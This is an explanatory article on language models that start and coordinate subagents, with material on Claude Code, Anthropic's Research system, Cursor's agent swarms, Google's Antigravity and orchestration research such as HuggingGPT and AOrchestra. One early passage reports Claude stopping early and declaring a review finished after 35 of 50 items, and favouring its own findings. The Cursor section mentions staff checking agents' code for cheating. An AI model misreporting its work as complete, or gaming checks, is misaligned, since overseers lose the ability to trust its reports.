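# Language models that spawn, direct and coordinate subagents on their own initiative

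## What it means for a model to assemble other models

Some AI systems let a language model start other language models. Partway through a task, the model requests a second model instance, writes instructions for it, and later uses the answer in its own results. It may start one instance or dozens at once, and in some products those instances can start more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works this way, as does an agent builder from the database company ClickHouse. Programmers were already chaining model calls together before such products existed, but now a model can decide during the task which other models to use and what each one does.

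### Agents, harnesses and subagents

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a spreadsheet on its own. Developers get round this with tool calls. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a request to read a file or run a search, and ordinary software carries it out and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, keeps the record of the session and enforces limits. A model that repeats this loop, with each step depending on the result of the last, is an agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models that autonomously use tools in a loop. Saying that such a model "chooses" or "decides" something means only that its output determines what happens, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

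Suppose a company has drafted an update for its investors and needs to check every factual claim in it against company records. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* (Tuggle and Chan, 2026) builds a demonstration around this job. If the draft contained thirty claims, one agent with a tool for reading files could check them all. It would open the sales ledger, compare the first figure, make a note, and go on to the second.

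The problem is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Every ledger page the agent opens takes up room in it, so by the twentieth claim the window is full of material about the first nineteen. The harness can summarise older text to free some space, but each summary loses detail. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists other problems with long jobs in a single window. Claude, Anthropic's model, may stop early and declare the work finished (after 35 of 50 items in a security review, in one illustration), and it tends to favour its own findings when checking them.

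So the agent may delegate the first claim to a second instance. It tells that instance where the ledger is and gets back a line such as "the ledger has 4.1 million, the draft has 4.4". The lead agent, which many sources call the orchestrator or the parent, divides the task and combines the results. Each subagent does one part of the task. According to ClickHouse's *Subagents*, the main benefit is that the lead agent receives the final answer without the intermediate steps. The ledger pages fill the subagent's context window, which isn't needed afterwards. Running several subagents in parallel is called fan-out.

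The harness handles a subagent as another tool. The software framework in *Orchestral AI* (2026) defines subagents as tools that contain their own agent. In Claude Code, the model calls a tool named Agent and supplies mainly a brief, the text that tells the subagent what to do. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the brief is the only content that passes from parent to subagent, so it has to include any file path or earlier decision the subagent needs. The harness also adds some standing material, such as the project's instruction files. A forked subagent is the exception because it starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation.

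### Fixed workflows and runtime composition

A programmer could get the thirty claims checked without any model deciding how to divide the work. The program would call a model to list the claims, loop through them, sending each to a model with the same prompt, and make a last call to write up the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "workflow" for systems like this, in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", and contrasts them with agents, which direct their own process. In prompt chaining, the simplest workflow, each call works on the output of the previous one, and ordinary code can check the intermediate results. ClickHouse offers both arrangements in one product, with an "agent chain" that runs agents in a fixed order and subagents for cases where the parent has to decide during the run.

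In runtime composition, a model decides during the task how to divide the work. For example, a lead agent checking the claims in a draft might find that twelve of them rest on a single ledger and give all twelve to one subagent. It might send three claims about contracts to a stronger model, and check a customer's quotation itself because delegating it would take longer. Nobody specified this division beforehand, and a different draft would lead to a different one.

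Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of such systems, have a more exact vocabulary for the contrast. They treat a workflow as a graph and separate the reusable template from the structure that a particular run uses. A template is a tuple $(V, E, \Phi, \Sigma, A)$:

- $V$ is the set of nodes, such as model calls, tool calls and checks.
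- $E$ is the set of directed edges between them.
- $\Phi$ holds the settings of each node, including its prompt and its model.
- $\Sigma$ is the policy that determines what runs next.
- $A$ is the set of changes that the system may make to the structure.

The realized graph is the graph that a single run uses. Every run has one, even in the most rigid pipeline, so a system counts as dynamic under this definition only if something chooses or revises part of the structure at inference time, while the trained model is in use. Yue and colleagues then ask when the structure is settled (before deployment, just before a run, or during it) and how much of it can change (nothing, a selection among existing parts, generation of new structure, or edits to a structure already running). Because selection counts as dynamic, the category includes models that only choose among existing parts as well as models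 that generate new ones.

The boundary between the two types is not sharp. *Building effective agents* describes a pattern called orchestrator-workers, in which a central model breaks up the task, delegates the pieces and combines the results. Anthropic classifies this pattern as a workflow, although the subtasks depend on how the central model interprets the input. The programmer decides that there will be an orchestrator and workers, and leaves the model to decide what the workers do. It is therefore more useful to ask who makes each decision than to ask whether the whole system is "fixed" or "dynamic".

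### The choices in a composition

Someone or something has to settle at least the following:

- Whether to delegate at all. A single claim may be quicker to check than to explain.
- How many subagents to start, and whether they may start others. The number of generations allowed below the first agent is the spawn depth.
- What each subagent is told, which covers both the instruction and the background material.
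- Which tools each one gets. A checker needs to read the ledger and has no business editing it.
- Which model runs each one, since a cheap model may do for simple lookups.
- Who may talk to whom. Subagents may report only to the lead agent, or they may also exchange messages.
- When to stop, both for each subagent and for the job as a whole.

Researchers have arrived at similar lists. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent as a combination of an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model, written $\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$. (The survey uses $\Phi$ for node settings instead.) The lead agent has two possible actions. $\text{Delegate}(\Phi)$ creates a subagent to the given specification and returns its result, and $\text{Finish}(y)$ ends the job with the answer $y$. The lead agent cannot use files or the web itself. It therefore settles three items on the list above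 through one sequence of actions, because the number of subagents is the number of times it delegates before it finishes. The only item it cannot choose is the lines of communication, since every subagent reports back to it.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns physics theory into computer-checkable proofs and divides things up in nearly the same way. Its lead agent sets each subagent's role, instructions, notes, files and model tier. Subagents that work in parallel get separate files to edit so that they do not overwrite one another. The lead agent follows this separation as a convention that the software does not enforce, which makes it weaker than a rule in the harness, even though both can produce the same behaviour.

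The table below shows who makes each choice in three arrangements. The first is a fixed pipeline. The second is Claude Code's predefined subagent types, described in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The third is a newer Claude Code feature, described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, in which the model writes a program that starts and connects the subagents.

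| Choice | Fixed pipeline | Predefined subagent types | Model writes the whole structure |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Whether to delegate | Programmer | Model, guided by descriptions that people write | User, or the model if the user turns on a setting |
| How many subagents | Programmer, perhaps as a rule (one per claim) | Model, up to 20 at once by default | Model, up to 16 at once by default and 1,000 per run |
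| What each is told | Programmer | People write the standing prompt; the model writes the brief | Model |
| Which tools each gets | Programmer | People, in the definition of the type | Model, within the user's permission rules |
| Which model runs it | Programmer | People set a default; the lead model can override it | Model, or else the session's model by default |
| Who may talk to whom | Programmer | Developers: reports go to the parent, and named agents can exchange messages | Model, through the program that passes results along |
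| When to stop | Programmer | Model, under an optional limit on turns | Model, through a stopping rule in the program |

The middle column is the most mixed. A person writes a small file with the name of a subagent type, a description of when to use it, a prompt, a list of tools and a model. Claude reads the description and decides when a task fits. People can take back much of that discretion by naming the subagent they want, forcing every subagent onto one model, or blocking the Agent tool. ClickHouse splits the work in a similar way. A person lists up to ten other agents that a parent may call, and can also let the parent start copies of itself. The parent then picks among them while it runs.

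Even so, the entry "people" in that column slightly overstates their role. Claude Code comes with a general-purpose subagent that the model can start without a user having defined anything. Anthropic's instructions for making a new type begin with asking Claude to write the file, which the user then reviews. Ruan and colleagues criticise ready-made types for a different reason. They argue that no finite set can cover the subtasks that turn up in open-ended work, and that building the set takes a lot of human engineering. They instead have the lead agent specify each subagent from scratch, which moves a system towards the right-hand column.

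Suppose a user asks Claude for a workflow to check the claims in an investor update. Claude might write a short JavaScript program in which one function call starts a subagent to list the claims and another starts a checker for each claim. Tuggle and Chan's version also has "skeptic" subagents alongside the verifiers. The program can set which model each stage uses, and it can keep subagents that read untrusted public text away from sensitive actions. The harness then runs the program in the background, either immediately or after the user approves the planned phases, depending on the permission settings. At launch, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* put the scale at tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in one session.

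With ordinary subagents, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next. Here the plan is written in code, and Anthropic says the script determines what runs next once the run begins. During the run, this closely resembles the fixed pipeline in the first column, except that a model wrote the program, and wrote it for this one draft. A pipeline that has to handle every draft tends to be more generic. The user can also save the program and run it again next quarter, which makes it a fixed workflow in every technical respect, though one designed by a model rather than a programmer.

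### Who designs the composition?

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) pictures advanced AI as many bounded services, some of which develop other services, rather than a single agent with its own goals. The deliberate-assembly view, which people associate with CAIS, holds that such services become a goal-directed agent only when people choose to assemble them into one.

Runtime composition calls that claim into question because it is no longer clear that a person makes the choice to assemble. The user in the example asked for a checked draft, and a model decided how many workers to use, what each would do and how to combine their results. The user may never have looked at those decisions. How reassuring the deliberate-assembly view is depends largely on whether the user's request, or the developer's decision to ship the feature, still counts as choosing to assemble.

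There are four main answers to who designs such a composition. The first is the people who assemble services, because they decided to connect the models and set them a task. The second is the developers, because the permissions and limits they set determine what any composition can be. The third is nobody in particular, because fan-out only spends more computation on the same task and creates no new agent. The fourth is the model itself, because its learned tendencies determine the roles, briefs and connections.

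## How a lead agent spawns, briefs and combines subagents

To choose between these answers, we need to know what happens between a request and a finished result, and who decides each step. In June 2025, Anthropic published a detailed account of one such system, Claude's Research feature, which handles questions that take many searches. The account is now dated. The system used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer tools have added a good deal to the design. But they still run the same basic cycle, in which a lead agent spawns a subagent, briefs it and gets back a summary.

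### One run of the cycle

Anthropic illustrates the system with a request for a list of AI agent companies in 2025. The lead agent first plans the work by estimating how complex the question is, choosing suitable tools, and deciding how many subagents to start and what each will do. It then saves the plan outside its context window. The window held 200,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and the harness cut off text beyond that, so a plan kept only in the conversation could be lost partway through the job.

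Next the lead agent calls the tool that starts subagents, typically three to five at once. Each call includes a brief. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. For the company question, one brief might ask for firms that sell coding agents, with the name, main product and founding year of each, taken from the firms' own sites. It might add that another subagent is covering customer service.

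The harness starts a new model instance with a fresh context window for each brief. In today's Claude Code, most subagents also load the project's instruction files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Explore subagent, which only searches and reads files, skips them to save time and money. When the lead model calls Explore, it specifies one of three levels of thoroughness.

Each subagent then searches, reads the results, looks for gaps and writes the next query, and repeats this until it has enough information. It can use three or more tools at the same time. When it finishes, it condenses its findings and returns them to the lead agent. Anthropic reports that running subagents in parallel, and tools in parallel within each one, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

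The lead agent combines the findings and checks whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can start more subagents or change its approach. Once they do, the harness passes everything to a separate citation agent, which matches claims in the report to places in the source documents. Anthropic's programmers built both the research loop and the citation step into the system, and the lead agent decides how to do the research within that loop.

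Anthropic's lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it did anything else. It couldn't correct a subagent that had misread its brief, and one slow search could hold up the entire run. Anthropic accepted these limits because waiting made coordination simpler.

### Early failures and the rules that followed

The lead agent in early versions of Anthropic's system delegated badly. It sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and others distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic had let the lead agent write short briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". That brief was too vague to divide the work, so one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

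Anthropic fixed most of this by rewriting prompts. Its engineers watched simulated runs step by step and added rules to the prompts about how much effort each type of task should take. Simple fact-finding should take 1 agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than 10 subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

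After that, the lead agent still chose how many subagents to use for each question, but it chose from ranges that people had written because its unaided choices had been poor. This supports the view that people remain the designers. But their control was limited, as Anthropic reports that small changes to the lead agent could change how the subagents behaved in ways nobody had predicted.

### What the windows hold and what they cost

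Delegating to subagents lets a lead agent work with more material than its own context window can hold. Suppose a job involves 70 company pages of 5,000 tokens each. The total of 350,000 tokens exceeds a 200,000-token window, so a single agent would have to drop or summarise the early pages before it reached the last ones. If ten subagents read seven pages each, every subagent takes in 35,000 tokens and returns a 500-token summary. The lead agent then receives 5,000 tokens, or 2.5% of its window.

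Subagents' summaries leave out a lot of detail. A 500-token summary of seven companies allows about 70 tokens for each, which is two or three sentences. If the user then asks which of the companies have an office in Lisbon, and no brief mentioned offices, the lead agent has to start more subagents because it never saw the pages the first ones read.

In Anthropic's 2025 data, an agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. If every token costs the same, a multi-agent system is nearly four times as expensive as a single agent. On an internal set of research questions, Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which the single agent failed to do with slow, sequential searches. The extra tokens may account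 for some of the gain. Anthropic does not say that both systems had the same token budget, and in its analysis of a web-browsing test, token use explained most of the variation in scores.

With a large fixed body of text, a team can be the cheaper option. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again at every step. If one agent with an unlimited window read the 70 pages one at a time, the model would process 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the next, and so on up to 350,000:

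$$5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 70) = 12{,}425{,}000$$

Each of the ten subagents stops after seven pages, so the same reading takes

$$10 \times 5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 7) = 1{,}400{,}000$$

which is about a ninth as much.

*The swarm that designs itself*, by the AI company Doubleword, reports an even larger gap on a real security audit of 512 files of the company's own code, about 2.4 million tokens in total. Doubleword projected from a partial run that a single agent would process roughly 300 million tokens, nearly all of them text it had already read. That would cost about $300 with the usual discount for repeated text and about $1,800 without it. Doubleword then ran a swarm in which a lead model designed its own team of readers and another agent challenged each finding. The swarm used 5.6 million tokens, cost about $6.70 and found 18 confirmed vulnerabilities. Doubleword is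 promoting its own software with these figures, and because the single agent's run was only partial, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it would have found.

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's. A team that searches the open web can always find more to read, which raises its cost. An audit has a fixed amount to read, and dividing it among subagents avoids a lot of rereading.

### Nested subagents and workflow scripts

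Subagents that can start their own subagents can handle larger jobs. To read 700 company pages, for example, a lead agent could start ten subagents, each of which starts ten more that read seven pages apiece. No agent's context window would come close to overflowing, but the lead agent would be reading summaries of summaries. If every agent returns 500 tokens, each agent in the middle condenses 5,000 tokens to 500, and the lead agent receives 5,000 tokens about 700 companies. That is about seven tokens per company, enough for little more than a name.

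Anthropic compares this kind of loss to a game of telephone. To avoid it, Anthropic suggests that subagents save their full results outside the conversation and return only a short reference to them. The lead agent, or whichever agent writes the final report, then opens the files it needs. This works particularly well for code, reports and charts, which lose the most when an agent paraphrases them.

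Claude can also save space in the lead agent's context window by writing a workflow script for its harness to run. For the 700 pages, it could write a loop that starts a reader for every seven pages, passes each result to a checker and collects the rows that pass into a table. The script can hold all the intermediate results, so the lead agent doesn't have to read a hundred summaries.

However, the model has to anticipate what the subagents might return when it writes the script. If a third of the pages turn out to be in Japanese, an ordinary lead agent can change the next brief, but a script continues unchanged unless the model included a step for handling unexpected results. Scripts are therefore better suited to jobs with many similar pieces, such as the claims in an investor update, than to open-ended research.

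### Cursor's tree of planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has taken nesting much further. In an experiment that Fortune (2026) described in January, the company set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. According to the programmer Simon Willison, planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. By Cursor's account, the browser was a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

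Cursor then rebuilt the system and tested it again. Wilson Lin of Cursor published the results in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* in July 2026. In the new version, a planner splits a goal into pieces, divides those further where necessary, and delegates the smallest ones to workers. Because planners never write code, their context windows stay free of low-level detail, and workers, which never plan, can use their whole windows for one narrow job. Lin suspects that this separation helps the swarm grow more than parallel work does. Cursor's staff fixed the two roles, but the models decide the shape of the tree, which grows with the task.

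The agents had to write a version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. Cursor gave them the 835-page manual but withheld the source code, the tests and internet access. It graded their work on a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, without telling them the suite existed. Staff then checked the code for cheating and shortcuts. The old and new swarms each ran with the same four combinations of models and the same time budget.

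After four hours, the new runs had passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and the old runs between 11% and 77%. All four new runs later reached 100%. The two systems behaved more differently than the scores suggest, most clearly in the runs where a single model, Grok 4.5, did both the planning and the work. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a merge conflict occurs when agents make incompatible changes.

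| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About one seventieth as many |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst single file | 7,771, with 1,173 agents involved | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the language for querying databases. Lin calls this failure "split-brain" design, in which two planners that don't know about each other build the same component differently in different parts of the program. Cursor dealt with it by prompting planners to make design decisions themselves instead of passing them down, and to check that agents in different branches of the tree aren't deciding the same question.

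Other planners knew about each other and kept undoing each other's edits. To address this, Cursor had the agents write their decisions into shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. When two documents disagree, a separate agent reconciles them, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references.

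The old and new swarms both eventually passed the full test suite with Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. The old swarm used 64,305 lines of code for the engine, compared with 9,908 for the new one. Most of the duplication would not have been visible from test scores alone.

A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, while a run with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as the workers cost $1,339. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes almost all of the difference to the price of the worker model's tokens.

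Cursor ran this test on its own product, and The Decoder reported the company's numbers without replicating them. Cursor compared one swarm with another, so the experiment can't show that a swarm does better than a single agent. SQLite's source code is public, so the models may have learned from it in training even though they couldn't look it up during the run. The prompts also don't work with every model. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model reacted more strongly to literal and emphasised wording and went into runaway spirals, so the company used GPT-5.5 instead.

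Most agents in use today don't work at this scale. The Decoder cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Antigravity's message board

In Research, a subagent could communicate only with the agent that started it. Google's later /swarm command, in its coding environment Antigravity, also lets agents communicate with each other. Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026) reports that Google previewed the command on 10 November 2026, when it launched its Gemini 4 Carbon model. The user writes one prompt, and Antigravity creates a team of agents to carry it out. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board.

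Each agent edits files in its own isolated workspace, which prevents the collisions that plagued Cursor's first swarm. Verifier agents run the tests and challenge the changes. The user can put Carbon in charge of architecture and checking, and leave routine edits to faster models. According to Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, the company tested the command internally for five weeks, and its engineers said they didn't want a black box. The finished version therefore shows users the message board, a list of the agents and a graph of what each one has done, and lets them steer any agent at any point. These controls give users a say in the composition, which users of Research never had.

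The public evidence for /swarm is mainly demonstrations. International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* describes one in which a team of Carbon agents, given a single prompt, turned old photographs and engineering drawings into an interactive 3D exhibition about the building of the Eiffel Tower. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the message board contributed.

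Three days after /swarm, Google announced /teamwork, another command for the same product. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) explains that each agent gets only the files and tools for its own subtask, to keep its context from drifting over jobs that last several days. The agents try out solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers such as a test suite or a simulator determine which ones work.

### Do subagents need a shared context?

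Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, objected to multi-agent designs in June 2025 because subagents lack shared context. A brief can't easily include every small decision behind its instructions. If one subagent in the company example converts revenues to dollars and another leaves them in euros, both have followed their briefs, but the lead agent receives a column of mixed currencies, perhaps with no sign of the error. The danger is greater in software, because the parts of a program depend on each other far more than the rows of a table do.

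Anthropic conceded much of this the same month in an account of its Research feature. It called multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or many parts depend on each other. It added that most coding tasks offer less truly parallel work than research does, and that models were not yet good at coordinating with other agents in real time.

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends staying in one conversation when each step needs the full output of the previous step, when two subagents would edit the same file, or when the job is small. It suggests delegating when a task requires exploring ten or more files or includes three or more independent pieces of work.

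Cursor's experiment is the best evidence here on whether coding has to be an exception. The old swarm behaved much as the objection predicts, including the three SQL packages. The new one built a program with many dependencies without giving every agent the same context. Its agents shared a record of decisions, kept in the design documents and in a folder that Lin calls the Field Guide. The agents write the guide themselves, within a length limit, and the harness shows its index to every new agent. The record is far shorter than the full history of the run.

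If Cursor's account is right, an agent needs to know what the others have decided but mostly doesn't need to know how they decided it. That would answer the objection for much software. But Cursor also replaced the version control system, added reviewers and changed the prompts, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the improvement came from the shared record.

A forked subagent addresses the objection more directly because it starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. But the copy takes up space in the subagent's context window that delegation was supposed to save. It also becomes incomplete as soon as the work begins, because two forks can't see each other's later choices.

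Messages between agents can fill that gap, and several vendors now offer them. Claude Code has agent teams, and Vercel, a web development company, has an experimental message board much like Google's. But agents that can message each other don't always coordinate well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* covers an informal test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a thriving colony in the video game. The colony survived but never prospered. At one point, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

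For some jobs, a subagent does better without the shared context. Anthropic recommends a fresh subagent for code review because it doesn't inherit the assumptions of the conversation that produced the code. Cursor tried giving some reviewers the worker's full transcript, others only its output, and others only the codebase. No single kind caught everything, and Lin found that combining reviewers who were shown different things was more reliable.

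## Language models that choose specialist AI models as tools

The subagents described so far have all been general-purpose language models, often the same model as the lead agent. A lead agent can also hand part of a task to a specialist model, such as one that only captions images or only turns text into speech. It then has to choose a model for each part, and may have only a few lines of description of each candidate.

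### HuggingGPT's four stages

In early 2023, ChatGPT could read and write only text. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) worked around this limit by connecting it to Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Each model did one narrow job, much like the bounded services Drexler described, and ChatGPT controlled their use.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks the system to describe it and read the description aloud. The request passes through four stages:

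1. **Task planning.** ChatGPT turns the request into a structured list of tasks. Each entry has a task type, a number, the numbers of any tasks it depends on, and its inputs. Task 0 is image captioning, with the photograph as its input. Task 1 is text-to-speech, which depends on task 0. The caption doesn't exist yet, so ChatGPT enters a placeholder that stands for the output of task 0.
2. **Model selection.** For each task, ordinary software finds the models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads, and puts the top few into a prompt with their descriptions. ChatGPT picks one and gives a reason.
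3. **Task execution.** The software runs the captioning model, puts the caption where the placeholder was, and runs the speech model on it. Tasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel.
4. **Response generation.** ChatGPT receives the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes a reply to the user.

The system often failed. Human judges found that it resolved 63% of 130 requests with GPT-3.5 as the controller, and only 16% with Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model. Planning was a particular weakness. On a small set of complex requests with correct plans written by experts, GPT-4 got the plan right for 41% of those that needed a chain of tasks and 58% of those with branching dependencies. Shen and colleagues add that the repeated calls to the controller took time, that model descriptions took up limited space in the prompt, and that ChatGPT sometimes broke the required format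 and caused errors in the program.

HuggingGPT also settled its list of tasks before seeing any results. *AgentOrch* (2026) tested newer models on this kind of advance planning and found that all eight did better when they could revise a plan after running it. In a test with three models, revisions based only on errors that software could detect before running anything gave 75.5% of the improvement from revising after a run. This suggests that many plans failed because a model had specified a call badly or connected one tool's output wrongly to the next tool's input.

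### How AOrchestra fills the four slots

HuggingGPT's controller chooses from existing models, whereas AOrchestra's lead agent specifies each subagent's instruction, context, tools and model. Ruan and colleagues published the prompts, which show how the lead agent sets each of these.

The instruction must be a specific subtask, such as extracting the second word from the abstract of a particular paper. The context holds relevant findings from earlier attempts, including what worked and what failed. For general research questions, the lead agent selects tools from a list that covers web search, reading pages, running code, and analysing images and audio. In the prompts for coding tasks, the requested output has no field for tools, so the lead agent fills only three slots. The lead agent selects the model from a list that comes with prices and advice to use cheaper models for simple tasks and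 more capable ones for complex reasoning. It has at most ten attempts, and each subagent has at most 50 steps.

One test question asked how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures shown at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in 2015 have a visible hand. The lead agent's first brief included catalogue numbers that turned out to belong to unrelated drawings, so its second brief ruled them out. The fifth subagent recorded that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves before it ran out of time. The lead agent copied this finding into the sixth subagent's context, had later subagents check the other animals, and correctly answered 11, at a total cost of $3.06.

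Ruan and colleagues tested the context slot separately on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. The system answered 86% of the questions correctly when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they received the lead agent's entire context, and 96% when they received a selection from it. The sample is small, and the best and worst results differ by six questions, but the results support the idea that subagents need some shared context and can do without most of it.

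With Gemini 3 Flash as both the lead agent and the subagents, AOrchestra solved 80% of GAIA's 165 questions, 53% of 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 82% of 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best competing system with the same model scored 66%, 34% and 64%.

Some other comparisons are less convincing. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the subagents, AOrchestra solved 76% of the software repairs, while a minimal single agent solved 84%. Claude Code was the only competitor that Ruan and colleagues describe as able to start subagents, and it scored 25% on the repairs with Claude Haiku 4.5. A minimal single agent scored 63% with the same model, so Claude Code probably wasn't running properly in this setup.

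### What choosing the model buys

The table shows GAIA results and average costs per question for different choices of subagent model. For comparison, a single agent running on Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% at $0.07.

| Model running the subagents | Questions solved | Average cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.5% | $0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |
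| GPT-5-mini | 67.3% | $0.28 |
| Lead agent chooses each time | 72.1% | $0.70 |
| Lead agent chooses, with an improved prompt | 75.2% | $0.57 |

Ruan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the lead agent's instructions over five rounds, showing it six runs with their scores and costs in each round. The new instructions made the lead agent cheaper and more accurate. Choosing a model each time then cost 28% less than using Gemini 3 Flash for everything, but was still about five percentage points less accurate. A user on a tight budget might prefer DeepSeek for everything, which cost a quarter as much as the improved mixture.

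The most expensive subagents weren't the best, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost more than Gemini 3 Flash but did worse overall, so a lead agent that treats price as a sign of quality would send its hardest subtasks to the weaker model.

### Training a model to route

A developer can also train the controller to choose. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely. The model works in a loop of up to 50 turns, and in each turn it can call a search engine, run code, or put a question to another model. The reward for a run $\tau$ is

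$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M(\tau) \cdot P & \text{if the run solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$M(\tau)$ is a list of numbers recording how often the run used each tool, whether the run succeeded, and how cheap and fast it was. Each entry is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 across a batch of runs. $P$ is a list of weights for what the user cares about. If two successful runs cost 5 cents and 30 cents, and these are the lowest and highest costs in the batch, their cost entries are 1 and 0. If the user gives cost a weight of 0.5, the 5-cent run's reward therefore increases by 0.5. A failed run gets no reward, regardless of its cost.

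The table compares the trained model, called Orchestrator, with untrained controllers. Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions from many academic subjects, FRAMES tests factual reasoning, and τ²-Bench tests how well models use software functions. Costs are averages over the first two benchmarks.

| Controller | What it can call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
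| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |

GPT-5 performed worse when it could delegate to other models. Su and colleagues attribute this to its sending most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Untrained Qwen3-8B instead relied heavily on GPT-5, which is expensive. After training, Qwen3-8B spread its calls more evenly, scored better and cost much less to run.

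In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, on only 960 problems to write plans of up to five steps. Each step gives the number of a worker model, an instruction, and a list of the earlier answers that the worker may see. For one programming puzzle, the Conductor's plan had model 2 devise an algorithm and model 0 implement it in Python with model 2's answer in view. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 for a plan that the software couldn't parse.

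The Conductor scored 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its best worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 84.8%. On the LiveCodeBench programming test it scored 83.9%, a point above GPT-5. Nielsen and colleagues also let the Conductor call itself as a worker, so it could see the result of its first plan and write another. On one coding benchmark where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the Conductor moved work to Claude and Gemini in its second plans, and its score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%.

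### Different models or more copies?

A lead agent that starts copies of itself has to decide how many to start and what to tell them, but it doesn't have to compare candidate models. The copies can only do what the lead agent could do itself with enough time and context. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT had to choose another model to produce a recording, because no number of its own copies could have made one.

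The case for variety is weaker when all the candidates are general-purpose language models. AOrchestra got its best GAIA result using Gemini 3 Flash throughout, and GPT-5 did better without other models to call. The main evidence for variety is the Conductor, whose mixture of workers beat each worker alone. This was partly because it made about three calls per question, but it still did better when Nielsen and colleagues let each worker revise its own answer up to five times. The Conductor had learned which workers to use from the results of thousands of plans, whereas GPT-5 had no such training with its pool.

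### What a description leaves out

An untrained controller that selects services by description has to rely on what their providers wrote. Suppose the photograph in the HuggingGPT example is a chest X-ray, and the most popular captioning model was trained mainly on holiday pictures. Its provider may have written only that it produces accurate captions. ChatGPT picks it, the model produces a confident caption about a person in a grey shirt, and the speech model reads the caption aloud accurately. ChatGPT can't see the image, so it can't check the caption directly. Ranking models by downloads doesn't help much, because downloads measure popularity, which Shen and colleagues say reflects quality only to some extent.

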